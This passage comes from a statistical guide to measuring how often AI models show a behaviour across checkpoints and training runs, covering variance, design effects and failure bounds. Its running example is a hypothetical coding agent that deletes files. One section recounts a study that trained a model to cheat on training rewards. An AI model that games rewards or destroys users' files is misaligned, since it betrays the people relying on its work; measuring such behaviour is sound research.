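The average and spread of a behaviour's rate across a set of checkpoints are easy to interpret only if the measured rates behave like draws from one distribution. One condition is that the rate must not be rising or falling over the stretch of training the checkpoints cover.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, should also be stable. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, so the last checkpoints differ very little, and their agreement may reflect only the small steps.

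Finally, the snapshots need enough training between them. Neighbouring snapshots share nearly all of their history, so ten of them can carry much less information than ten independent checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues saved snapshots of their larger models 1,000 steps apart and assumed that the scores were independent. For 34 of 39 benchmarks, their noise estimate from 20 snapshots was within 20% of the estimate from 30, which they considered adequate. But the 20 were among the 30, which makes close agreement likely. If scores are independent and follow a bell curve, an estimate from 20 snapshots falls within 20% of the true noise only about 78% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 50 snapshots.

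A trend check takes four steps:

1. Test n snapshots on the same prompts and list their rates in order of training.
2. Count P, the number of pairs in which the later snapshot has the higher rate. With no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is τ = 4P/(n(n − 1)) − 1. It is 1 if the rate always rises and −1 if it always falls.
3. Compare τ with its standard deviation when there is no trend and the snapshots are independent, √(2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1))). A value more than two standard deviations from zero suggests a trend.
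4. Plot the rates, fit a line and look at what remains. If snapshots above the line tend to have neighbours above it, they are too close together.

Suppose the last ten snapshots of a coding agent, each tested on 10,000 tasks, delete files in 4.1%, 3.6%, 3.9%, 3.3%, 3.5%, 2.9%, 3.1%, 2.6%, 2.8% and 2.4% of tasks. The later snapshot has the higher rate in only 4 of the 45 pairs, so Kendall's τ = 16/90 − 1 = −0.82. With ten snapshots and no trend, τ would have a standard deviation of 0.25, so −0.82 is very strong evidence that the rate fell.

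Ignoring the trend would overstate both the final snapshot's rate and the chance variation between snapshots. The average of the ten rates is 3.2%, a third higher than the final snapshot's 2.4%. Their standard deviation is 0.56 percentage points, but only 0.21 around a fitted line, little more than sampling noise would produce. Most of the spread comes from the agent's improvement during training.

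A value of τ near zero is weaker evidence, because noise can hide a trend, and a rate that falls and then rises can also give zero. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used τ in *MaP* to measure how steadily benchmark scores rise during pretraining. On RACE, a reading test, τ was 0.237 for individual snapshots and 0.745 when they replaced each snapshot with an average of the latest four. The individual scores were too noisy to show the improvement clearly.

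### Averaging weights creates a new checkpoint

The averages in that experiment were averages of weights, not of scores. At each point where they want to evaluate a model, Wang and colleagues take its last N snapshots, with weights θ₁ to θ_N, and build a new model from them:

θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θ_N)/N

They test the averaged model but continue training from the latest original snapshot. They reason that each snapshot's weights equal an ideal set plus random noise. If the noise averages zero and is roughly independent between snapshots, averaging N snapshots divides the noise variance by N.

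This makes the weights less noisy, but the rate of the averaged model is not the average rate of the originals. In general,

p(θ̄) ≠ (p(θ₁) + … + p(θ_N))/N

Suppose a coding agent has a single weight θ and deletes files in a fraction θ² of tasks. Two snapshots with weights 0.1 and −0.1 each delete files in 1% of tasks, so their average rate is 1%. But their average weight is 0, and a model with that weight never deletes files. The average rate of the snapshots is guaranteed to match the rate of the averaged model only if the rate changes linearly between the snapshots' weights, and there is no general reason to expect that.

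Wang and colleagues expect the averaged model to differ from the checkpoints it was made from. They argue that it approximates what the run would have produced if the developer had gradually lowered the learning rate. Weight averaging is therefore a good way to follow progress during training, when the raw scores fluctuate, but a poor way to estimate how often the original checkpoints show the behaviour.

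It also does not measure variation between runs. Wang and colleagues report that averaging reduces variance between runs, but their evidence comes from three models trained on different texts, one each for mathematics, code and general knowledge. Averaging smoothed the models' score curves and made it easier to see which text was best for which subject. The experiment did not include repeated runs on the same text, so it cannot show how much results would vary between such runs.

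Their second technique also changes what is measured. For tasks such as mathematics and code, they report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a behaviour with rate p on a given task, the equivalent is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With k = 16, an agent that deletes files in 1% of attempts at a task would score 15%, and one that deletes them in 21% would score 98%. These figures are useful if users will make 16 attempts, but they are not the rate per attempt.

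Some developers release a model whose weights are the average of several snapshots. The evaluator should test this averaged model directly, because its rate of the behaviour may differ from those of the snapshots. To estimate the snapshots' average rate, the evaluator has to test each one and average the results.

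## Separating differences between checkpoints from sampling noise

Checkpoints with identical true rates still get different measured rates. If ten coding agents all delete files in 3% of tasks, and an evaluator tests each on 100 tasks, the measured rates will typically run from about 1% to 6%. An evaluator who took that spread at face value would wrongly conclude that the training is erratic. To find out how much the checkpoints' true rates differ, the evaluator has to calculate the spread that sampling alone would produce and subtract it.

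### The two-level model

Suppose K independent runs of a recipe produce K checkpoints. Their true rates p₁ to p_K are draws from a distribution whose mean μ is the recipe mean rate and whose variance B is the between-checkpoint variance. The evaluator takes n samples from each checkpoint, with a new prompt from D for each sample.

As in the earlier formula for a deployed checkpoint, one checkpoint's measured rate has variance B + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/n. Since E[pᵢ²] = B + μ²,

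E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = μ − (B + μ²) = μ(1 − μ) − B

Averaging over K independent checkpoints divides the variance by K:

Var(overall mean) = B/K + (μ(1 − μ) − B)/(Kn)

Only more checkpoints reduce the first term.

The intraclass correlation is the share of a single outcome's variance that comes from differences between checkpoints:

r = B/(μ(1 − μ))

It is also the correlation between two outcomes from the same checkpoint. It is 0 if all checkpoints have the same rate, and 1 if each checkpoint either always or never shows the behaviour.

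If the ten coding agents represent every run the recipe could produce, B is 0.0036, as calculated earlier, μ(1 − μ) is 0.0291 and r is 0.124. In terms of r, the variance of the overall mean is

Var(overall mean) = μ(1 − μ)/(Kn) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The factor 1 + (n − 1)r is the design effect, the amount by which shared checkpoints inflate the variance. Dividing the total number of samples by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would be equally informative about the recipe mean. With ten checkpoints of the coding agent, the results are:

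| Samples per checkpoint | Total samples | Standard error if all were independent (points) | Correct standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1.71 | 2.48 | 47 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.54 | 1.96 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.17 | 1.90 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 81 |

An evaluator who treated the 10,000 samples as independent would report an error bar eleven times too small. The samples carry about as much information as 80 samples, each from a separate run, and further testing of the same ten checkpoints cannot raise that number above K/r, or 81. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from how many bad runs happen to be among the ten.

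Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a network simulation that records a million data packets in one run, which still counts as one experimental unit. By default, it recommends summarising each independent run as one number and calculating statistics from those numbers. This applies only when the question is about the recipe, because for a question about one of the ten checkpoints, each of its 1,000 samples counts as a separate observation.

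The denominator of r has to be the variance of a single outcome. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) points out that using the variance of an average score instead makes the result depend on the size of the test. For the coding agent with 1,000 samples per checkpoint, that calculation would give 0.0036/(0.0036 + 0.0000255), or 0.993, even though the checkpoints haven't changed.

### Snapshots of one run

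Snapshots of one run are related to each other much as samples from one checkpoint are, so the same formula applies. Let σ² be the variance of a snapshot's score across many runs, and ρ the average correlation between two snapshots of the same run. The average score of m snapshots from one run has variance

Var(snapshot average) = σ²/m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the standard deviation of a benchmark's run noise is three times that of its snapshot noise, run noise makes up nine tenths of the variance. The correlation between snapshots from the same run, ρ, is then 0.9, and 20 snapshots from one run are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.9), or 1.1, independent runs. The last 20 snapshots from each of five runs, 100 in total, are equivalent to about 5.5 independent runs. An evaluator needs several runs to estimate ρ.

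*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run. Its statistical models either give each run its own random offset (a random intercept) or cluster the standard errors by run. Fine-tuned models that share a pretrained model are not independent either. The MultiBERTs collection has 125 fine-tuned models, five from each of 25 pretraining runs, and *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses only one per pretraining run so that its 25 results are independent.

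If researchers ignore these levels, they can mistake noise for a real difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines tests of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. For two standard measures, differences between versions of the tool accounted for only 9% and 10% of the variance in scores, and most of the rest came from training seeds and snapshots. Those shares may be slightly too high, because each version's average score still contains some seed noise.

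### Dividing a budget between runs and samples

If a training run costs C times as much as a sample, K runs with n samples each cost K(C + n) in units of one sample. Substituting K = budget/(C + n) into the variance formula and minimising over n gives

n = √(C × (1 − r)/r)

This has the same form as the earlier rule for prompts and repeated samples. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) uses it to divide compute between different programs for one research idea and repeated runs of each program, and credits it to William Cochran's 1977 work on sampling.

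If a run of the coding agent's recipe takes as much compute as 10,000 samples, the best n is 100 × √(0.876/0.124), or about 266. Compute equal to a million samples is then enough for 97 runs with 266 samples each, which gives a standard error of 0.62 points. The choice of n matters little near the best value. For example, 90 runs with 1,000 samples each give 0.63 points. But 50 runs with 10,000 samples each give 0.85 points, because half of the compute goes to samples that barely reduce the error.

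The best design depends heavily on r:

| r | Standard deviation of true rates, if the mean is 3% (points) | Best number of samples per checkpoint | What 10,000 samples from one checkpoint are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.124 | 6.0 | 266 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 995 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.54 | 3,161 | 909 |
| 0.0001 | 0.17 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Even an r as small as 0.001 removes more than 90% of the information in a 10,000-sample test of one checkpoint. It is also very hard to detect. With 100 samples per checkpoint, it raises the variance of the measured rates by only 10%, so a small pilot study can easily estimate r as zero.

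If the estimate of r is zero, the formula divides by zero. *The Implementation Lottery* avoids this by listing the whole-number designs that fit the budget and choosing the one with the smallest predicted variance. When r is zero, that design is a single run with as many samples as possible. An evaluator with data from only a few runs should be reluctant to accept this result, and could repeat the calculation with the largest r consistent with the data.

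Researchers often repeat runs on one model when they should train more models. To test a method for removing the influence of chosen training data from a finished model, they usually train one model and run the method on it three to ten times. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) instead trained image classifiers from 75 seeds in each of 15 scenarios and ran removal ten times on every classifier.

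The average intraclass correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.95 for methods that involve chance, depending on the method and the measure. It was 1 for methods without chance, because repeating them on the same model always gives the same result. Under the budget formula, the best number of removal runs per trained model averaged five or fewer for every method. The correlations describe whole test scores, not single yes-or-no outcomes, so they are not comparable with the coding agent's 0.124.

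### Estimating the between-checkpoint variance

The evaluator usually has to estimate B from the test itself, which takes six steps:

1. Calculate each checkpoint's measured rate p̂ᵢ and the mean of these rates, p̄.
2. Calculate their observed variance, s² = Σ(p̂ᵢ − p̄)²/(K − 1).
3. Estimate the sampling variance by averaging p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)/(n − 1) over the checkpoints.
4. Subtract the sampling variance from s² to get the estimate of B. If the result is negative, report zero.
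5. Test whether the checkpoints could all have the same rate. Calculate X² = nΣ(p̂ᵢ − p̄)²/(p̄(1 − p̄)) and compare it with a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.
6. Report an interval for B.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten checkpoints from each of the two hypothetical recipes, on 100 different tasks per checkpoint:

| | Recipe with one bad run in ten | Recipe with equal rates |
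|---|---|---|
| Deletions per checkpoint | 1, 0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 21 | 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, 3, 2, 6, 1, 3 |
| Mean rate | 3% | 3% |
| Observed variance | 0.00404 | 0.00027 |
| Sampling variance | 0.00026 | 0.00029 |
| Estimate of B | 0.0038 | 0 |
| X² | 125 | 8.2 |
| p-value | below 0.001 | 0.51 |
| Standard error of the recipe mean (points) | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Both tests found 30 deletions in 1,000 tasks. The standard error in the last row, s/√K, includes both sources of variation, so the evaluator can calculate it without B. Dividing X² by K − 1 estimates the design effect as 13.9 for the first recipe, close to the true 13.2, and 0.9 for the second.

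The chi-square distribution is a rough approximation here because the checkpoints average only three deletions each. A permutation test avoids this approximation. The evaluator pools all 1,000 outcomes, randomly divides them into ten groups of 100, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these random divisions in which X² is at least as large as the observed value.

The interval in step 6 is often very wide. If the measured rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from √((K − 1)/u) to √((K − 1)/l) times the estimate, where u and l are the points that cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom:

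| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × estimate | 6.3 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 × estimate | 2.9 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.69 × estimate | 1.8 × estimate |
| 20 | 0.76 × estimate | 1.5 × estimate |

Squaring the limits and subtracting the sampling variance from each gives an approximate interval for B. For the recipe with equal rates, the standard deviation of the true rates could be anywhere from 0 to 2.4 points. The test found no evidence of a difference between checkpoints, but it could not have ruled out a fairly large one.

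The bell-curve assumption fails badly if most runs are alike and a few are very different. The coding agent's recipe produces no bad checkpoint in 35% of sets of ten runs. The estimate of B would then be close to zero, and the interval for the standard deviation would end near 1.5 points, although the true value is 6. With three runs, there would be no bad checkpoint 73% of the time.

### Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts

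Evaluators usually give all checkpoints the same prompts. The model then needs a term for prompts that are risky for every checkpoint and another for prompts that are risky only for some. With m shared prompts and n samples per checkpoint on each one,

Var(overall mean) = B/K + P/m + I/(Km) + W/(Kmn)

P is the variance of the prompts' average rates. I is the prompt-by-checkpoint variance, which measures how much checkpoints differ in which prompts they fail on. W is the average variance of a single outcome for a given checkpoint and prompt.

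Suppose ten coding agents each attempt the same 100 tasks once. Each agent is sensitive to 5% of the tasks, and it deletes files in 60% of attempts at those tasks and never at the others. Every agent therefore has a rate of 3%, so B is zero. If the agents are all sensitive to the same tasks, P is 0.0171, I is zero and the standard error is 1.35 points. If each agent has its own random set of sensitive tasks, P is zero, I is 0.0171 and the standard error is 0.54 points. Chang and colleagues' models were closer to the first case, since per-prompt rates correlated at 0.81 between pretraining runs on the same data.

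The spread between checkpoints does not reflect P, because an unlucky choice of tasks raises every agent's measured rate together. In the case with shared sensitivities, s/√K would be only about 0.35 points. An evaluator who wants only the recipe mean should therefore give each checkpoint different prompts, which reduces P/m to P/(Km). To compare checkpoints or estimate B, the evaluator should instead use the same prompts for every checkpoint, so that P cancels out. With shared prompts, the noise to subtract from s² in step 4 is I/m + W/(mn).

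Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used this model for small game-playing agents that have to find a red ball on a grid. He trained two designs of agent from the same 30 seeds and tested every final agent three times on 64 maps, which serve as the prompts. Detecting a 10-point gap in success between the two designs takes about ten pairs of runs, or about a hundred if the evaluator records only whether each run "acquired" the task.

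The yes-or-no verdict is so much worse because 76% of its variance is evaluation noise. A run passes if two consecutive checks during training reach a threshold, and each check covers only 32 maps, so chance decides many borderline cases. Recording only whether each checkpoint passes a threshold creates the same problem. It is better to record the measured rates and test checkpoints near the threshold for longer.

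A study of image classifiers shows how much the prompt-by-checkpoint term can matter. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times from different seeds and tested each copy on the same 10,000 photographs. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and some pairs of runs differed by more than a point. But the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the photographs beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

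A trained classifier always gives the same answer to the same photograph, so this variation was not sampling noise. Different runs made mistakes on different photographs, almost independently. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one difficult photograph correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the mistakes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right. The measured figure was 21.83%.

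Jordan's estimate of the true variance subtracts the variance that independent mistakes would produce. With m photographs, it is

m/(m − 1) × (variance of test accuracy between runs − (1/m²) × Σ vⱼ)

where vⱼ is the variance between runs of the result on photograph j. Independent mistakes alone would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The true standard deviation came out at 0.033 points, so the test set had exaggerated the variance between runs about twentyfold.

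Wang points out that, in language-model tests, adding up the variances of individual questions gives the correct variance of a score across sampling seeds, because the evaluator draws each answer independently. The sum can be wrong across training seeds, because one training run can do better or worse on many questions at once. Jordan's formula measures the variance that these shared shifts add, which was tiny for his fully trained classifiers.

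### How much training runs differ in practice

Jordan's conclusion that fully trained runs are nearly equal in quality had two exceptions. The first was unstable fine-tuning. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller one, the standard deviation of test-set scores fell from 0.80 points to 0.21 after the correction. For the larger one, it fell only from 2.24 to 2.08, so those runs did differ in quality.

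The other exception was test data unlike the training data. A classifier trained on photographs had a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches. Many safety tests use deliberately unusual prompts, and many evaluators study fine-tuned models, so these exceptions may be a better guide to safety evaluation than the main result.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and tested each model on 1,000 questions. The three models left out the requested final line in 10%, 41% and 3% of their answers. Sampling error on 1,000 questions is at most about 1.6 points, so nearly all of this variation came from training.

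By the method above, r is about 0.28. If that is right, even an unlimited number of questions to one of these models would estimate the recipe's mean failure rate less precisely than four independent samples would. But three runs leave r very uncertain. The interval for the standard deviation of the failure rate would extend to 127 percentage points. The true standard deviation of a set of rates can't exceed 50 points, so this is another sign that the bell-curve assumption is wrong here.

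The three models' accuracies were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Their standard deviation was 4.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos give an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 for it. The 7.7-point range was larger than every difference between datasets and training methods they were trying to explain. Other behaviours barely changed. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, and their typical reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words long. The lengths are better evidence of stability because, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos note, a rate of 100% leaves little room for variation. An evaluator therefore has to estimate B separately for each behaviour, even within the same three runs.

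Small tests make real differences harder to identify. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of robot controller to put a green ball in a basket, using several seeds and five amounts of training data. He usually tested each trained controller on ten fixed arrangements of the balls. When he retested a controller, its score changed by 2 successes out of 10 on average, about what chance would produce.

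For each kind of controller and amount of data, Cowling used an exact test of whether all the models had the same success rate. Four of the 20 tests gave a p-value below 0.05, although only one would be expected by chance. Two of the four kinds of controller showed no convincing difference between seeds. For the SmolVLA controller, four seeds trained on the same 50 demonstrations scored 3, 9, 3 and 6 out of 10 (p = 0.022). The clearest difference was for Diffusion Policy, where one seed scored 6 out of 10 and another scored 0 in both of its tests.

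Cowling also estimated the design effect by dividing the observed variance between models by the variance expected if episodes were independent. The ratio was 1.3 to 1.6 for three of the controllers and 3.0 for Diffusion Policy. With ten episodes per model, 3.0 corresponds to an r of about 0.22. However, repeat tests of the same Diffusion Policy models also varied 2.2 times as much as expected, so changes in conditions between tests may explain part of the 3.0. Only repeat tests of the same models can separate variation due to test conditions from variation due to training.

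A reversal between seeds can also look more convincing than it is. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own answers, three runs of one method were tested on the same 175 problems. The first run learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. The second gained 19 and lost 29, and the third gained 18 and lost 24. The paper attributes the reversal to the training seed because the problems were identical. Using identical problems rules out the choice of problems as the cause, but the results could still differ by chance. A chi-square test of whether the runs have the same ratio of gains to losses gives p = 0.08, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

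Evidence that runs agree can be just as weak. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, the standard deviation between training runs is 0.3 points, but it comes from only three runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.16 to 1.9 points, even before subtracting sampling noise.

### Error bars when the training run is the unit

*Shallow Beliefs* shows what can go wrong with error bars and how to check a conclusion. In it, Jose and Stastny fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that describe cheating on training rewards as acceptable. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to cheat, and measured how often it misbehaved in other situations. They repeated the reinforcement learning four times, and did five similar runs without the documents.

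Their main error bars come from a bootstrap that treats each evaluation sample as the unit. It repeatedly resamples the pooled scores of all the runs, with replacement, and measures how much the result changes. With enough scores per run, such error bars shrink towards zero, even if there are only two runs and they give completely different results. For ten checkpoints of the coding agent with 1,000 samples each, this method would give a standard error of about 0.17 points instead of 1.9.

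When Jose and Stastny gave each run a single score, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four scores spanning 0.37 to 0.55 must have a standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.10, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.04 to 0.05. Evaluating the same four models more could reduce that standard error only by removing whatever sampling noise remains in their scores.

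Their conclusion that the documents made misbehaviour worse still holds. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into a group of four and a group of five, and the actual division gives the largest difference in means. The permutation test's p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008, which is the smallest possible with so few runs, however large the difference.

Some designs have too few runs to produce a significant result. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) notes that with five pairs of runs, a common rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if all five differences go the same way. The minimum is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. The paper computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples both the training seeds and the people whose data the models analyse. An evaluator of language models could resample checkpoints and prompts in the same way.

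Resampling checkpoints is much better than resampling a pool of scores, but it still gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few runs. With four runs, the bootstrap standard error is on average about √(3/4), or 0.87, times what it should be. A 95% interval should also extend 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, rather than 1.96, to allow for uncertainty in the standard error. Together, these two errors make the bootstrap interval about half as wide as it should be.

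To compare two recipes, the evaluator can estimate in advance how many runs each one needs. If σ is the standard deviation of measured scores between runs and Δ is the difference to detect, a test with 80% power at the 5% significance level needs about

K = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

runs of each recipe. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per recipe and a 2-point gain about 99. These figures imply a σ of about 5 points. The guide warns against using the variation between snapshots or between prompts as σ, because neither measures how much the result would change in a new run.

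Many studies have only one run per condition, so they cannot estimate σ. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures how fine-tuning on thirteen datasets changes the behaviour of eight models, with one seed for each combination. The paper acknowledges that its intervals do not include the full variation between fine-tuning runs. In a study of this size, repeating every combination several times would take a lot of compute, but repeating ten of them once would give ten pairs of runs. If the variation is similar across combinations, pooling the differences within those pairs gives an estimate of σ with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 1.8 times the estimate, about as precise as one from eleven runs of a single combination.

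## Bounding how often a training run produces a failing model

The between-checkpoint variance measures how much the runs of a recipe differ, but a customer who will receive one run wants to know how likely it is to fail. That probability needs its own estimate, because the mean rate does not determine it. With a bar of 5%, a third hypothetical recipe for the coding agent has the same mean as the two from earlier but fails far more often:

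| Deletion rates of the runs | Mean rate | Recipe failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3% in every run | 3% | 0% |
| 1% in nine runs out of ten, 21% in the tenth | 3% | 10% |
| 1% in six runs out of ten, 6% in the other four | 3% | 40% |

Since a rate can't be negative, the failure probability is at most μ/τ, the mean divided by the bar (Markov's inequality). With a mean of 3% and a bar of 5%, the bound is 60%, which is too loose to be useful.

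### When no run resembles the mean

If a recipe's runs fall into two groups, its mean is

mean = (1 − β) × average of passing runs + β × average of failing runs

and there may be no run near it. The RoBERTa-large recipe of Choi and colleagues, described earlier, had a mean score of 0.884 over 59 runs, well above the bar of 0.70, yet 12 of those runs failed. With most of the others near 0.97, the failing ones must have averaged about 0.55, on a scale where guessing gives 0.50.

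Training runs for agents can also split into good and bad groups. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites, to correct mistakes such as overlooking a filter for remote jobs. In five training runs, the agent correctly clicked the filter in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of test situations. The mean is 53%, but no run scored between 24% and 76%. They also repeated the training for one of the harder corrections ten times and estimated the chance of a bad run at about 30%. Their test for whether those ten runs formed two groups gave p = 0.07, which is only suggestive evidence.

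Pretraining can fail like this too. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models that differed only in their initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the others ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The exact threshold for failure hardly matters here, because any value between 19.7 and 21.6 gives three failures.

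With very few runs, it is hard to tell whether scores form two groups or one wide spread. Sumit, Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, trained a small model to imitate a larger one that picks the right software function for a request. With one method, the scores split clearly, with two runs at about 85% and a third at 0.9% because the model stopped writing before it named a function. With another method, five runs scored 31.5%, 48.7%, 62.2%, 81.1% and 82.0%. The paper also describes these scores as two groups, but they could just as well come from one wide distribution.

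*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) recommends analysing the probability of a successful run separately from the performance of the successful runs. It also notes that someone who trains only one or a few models will probably see the most common outcome. For the coding agent's recipe, that is a rate of 1%, not the mean of 3%. A small change to the recipe can also abruptly change the most common outcome. If the share of failing runs fell from 55% to 45%, the most common outcome would switch from failing to passing.

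### From a count of failed runs to a bound

Choi and colleagues propose that whoever trains a model should publish a "recipe card" with a bound on the failure probability. The procedure has five steps:

1. Specify the recipe, the evaluation data and the bar τ.
2. Before any run, choose the tolerance ε (the highest acceptable failure probability), the error level δ (the highest acceptable chance of approving a recipe that exceeds the tolerance) and the number of runs N.
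3. Execute the recipe N times with fresh seeds, without using the evaluation data to select runs or stop them early.
4. Count the k runs that fail, including any that the developer would normally discard, and calculate the upper bound U.
5. Approve the recipe if U is no higher than ε, and publish every run's score either way.

U is the same exact binomial bound as for a count of bad samples, with runs in place of samples and δ in place of 5%. If no run fails, the formula gives U = 1 − δ^(1/N). The smallest number of runs that can support an approval is therefore log δ / log(1 − ε), rounded up:

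| Tolerance and error level | Fewest runs, if none fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 459 |

One of the coding agent's ten runs fails the 5% bar. At an error level of 10%, the upper bound U is 34%, so the evaluator can say with 90% confidence that at most about a third of the recipe's runs fail. If none of the ten had failed, U would be 21%, still above the true failure rate of 10%.

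An evaluator who tested a single run would miss the failing group nine times in ten. A passing run counts as one run however many samples the evaluator takes from it, and the formula then gives an upper bound of 90% on the share of runs that fail. *Below the Noise Floor* reports two training methods that never collapsed in the four runs observed for each. The upper bound for each method is 44%, so either could still be unreliable.

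An estimate of the failure rate has to count every run, which people who publish models rarely do. None of the documents in Choi and colleagues' survey of 300 adapted models gave a failure rate. Two publishers wrote that they had released the best of three seeds, and another mentioned discarding a run that had collapsed to guessing. A published score may be the best of several runs, so a reader who retrains one of these models with the same recipe may get a lower score.

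Changing only the seed between runs may not be enough to bound how often training produces a failing model. Sahu and Pandey found that the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance in their agents' results. The rest came from which training examples a run drew and from nondeterminism in the computation. If twenty-two runs used different seeds but the same draw of the data, they could all pass, and a customer whose run draws new data could still get a bad model.

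An evaluator can't simply add runs until the recipe passes, because each attempt is another chance to approve a bad recipe. Two attempts, each with an error level of 10%, could together approve a bad recipe up to 20% of the time. To keep the total error level at 10%, the evaluator has to divide it between the attempts in advance, for example 5% each.

### Comparing the bound with the mean

To see how well such rules work, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned nine models on four amounts of data, which makes 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. They then randomly split each recipe's runs into 29 for the decision and 30 held out, and repeated the split 1,000 times. They counted an approval as an error if more than 10% of the held-out runs failed.

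| Approve the recipe if | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Share of approvals in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean score clears the bar | 27 | 27 | 48% |
| The mean minus two standard deviations clears the bar | 16 | 11 | 4.3% |
| At most 10% of the runs fail | 19 | 12 | 8.9% |
| The upper bound is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0.6% |

The second rule does well with 29 runs, but it approves more recipes after five runs than after 59. A small set of runs often contains no collapsed run, so its standard deviation is too small. The third rule has a similar weakness, because it estimates the failure probability as zero when none of five runs fails.

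The stricter rule approves 9 recipes, 18 fewer than the mean rule does. Fifteen of those 18 failed in more than 10% of their runs, so refusing them was probably right. The other three failed in 3 to 5 of 59 runs, which is within the tolerance but too close to it for 59 runs to settle. That is the rule's main cost, and it falls on recipes that fail occasionally:

| True failure probability | Chance of approval with 22 runs | Chance of approval with 59 runs |
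|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 98% |
| 3% | 51% | 74% |
| 5% | 32% | 43% |
| 10% | 10% | 6% |

To give a recipe that fails in 5% of runs an 80% chance of approval, the developer would need to plan 128 runs.

The 0.6% error rate depends on which recipes were in the study, so it isn't guaranteed for other collections. If every recipe in a collection failed 11% of the time, the rule would approve few of them, but every approval would be an error. In any collection, a recipe whose failure rate exceeds the tolerance has at most a 10% chance of approval.

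The procedure takes little compute for small models and an impractical amount for large ones. Fifty-nine runs took 7 minutes on one chip for BERT-base and 2.6 hours for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, because each run was a brief fine-tuning. Safety training for one of the billion-weight models described earlier took about 30 chip-hours, so repeating it 22 times would take about 660, and 22 complete runs including pretraining would take about 17,000. A developer who can do only three runs gets an upper bound of 54% on the failure rate, even if all three pass.

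Choi and colleagues agree that developers should keep testing each model before using it, but argue that bounding the failure probability is still necessary because a customer has to choose a recipe before any model exists, and automated retraining may skip the test. If every model is certain to be tested reliably, though, the failure probability matters mostly because it determines how many training runs are needed. A recipe that fails with probability β needs 1/(1 − β) runs on average to produce a passing model, which is only 1.26 for RoBERTa-large.

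A bound also applies only to the training recipe that was tested. BERT-base passed in all 59 runs on questions and answers but failed in 20 of 29 runs after the researchers adapted it to dialogue data. For Mistral-7B, a second recipe with longer training, a lower learning rate and other changes reduced failures from 21% of runs to 2%.

### Runs close to the bar

The classifiers of Choi and colleagues had no sampling noise on their fixed evaluation set. An agent's measured deletion rate does, and this can put a run on the wrong side of the bar. The chance that a run's measured rate exceeds 5% is:

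| True rate of the run | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 4% | 21% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 6% | 56% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 21% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

For the coding agent, 100 tasks per run are plenty because all its runs are far from the bar. But if every run of a recipe had a rate of 4%, none would fail, yet about a fifth would seem to fail when tested on 100 tasks each. The opposite error is more dangerous. If every run had a rate of 6%, all of them would fail, but 44% would seem to pass.

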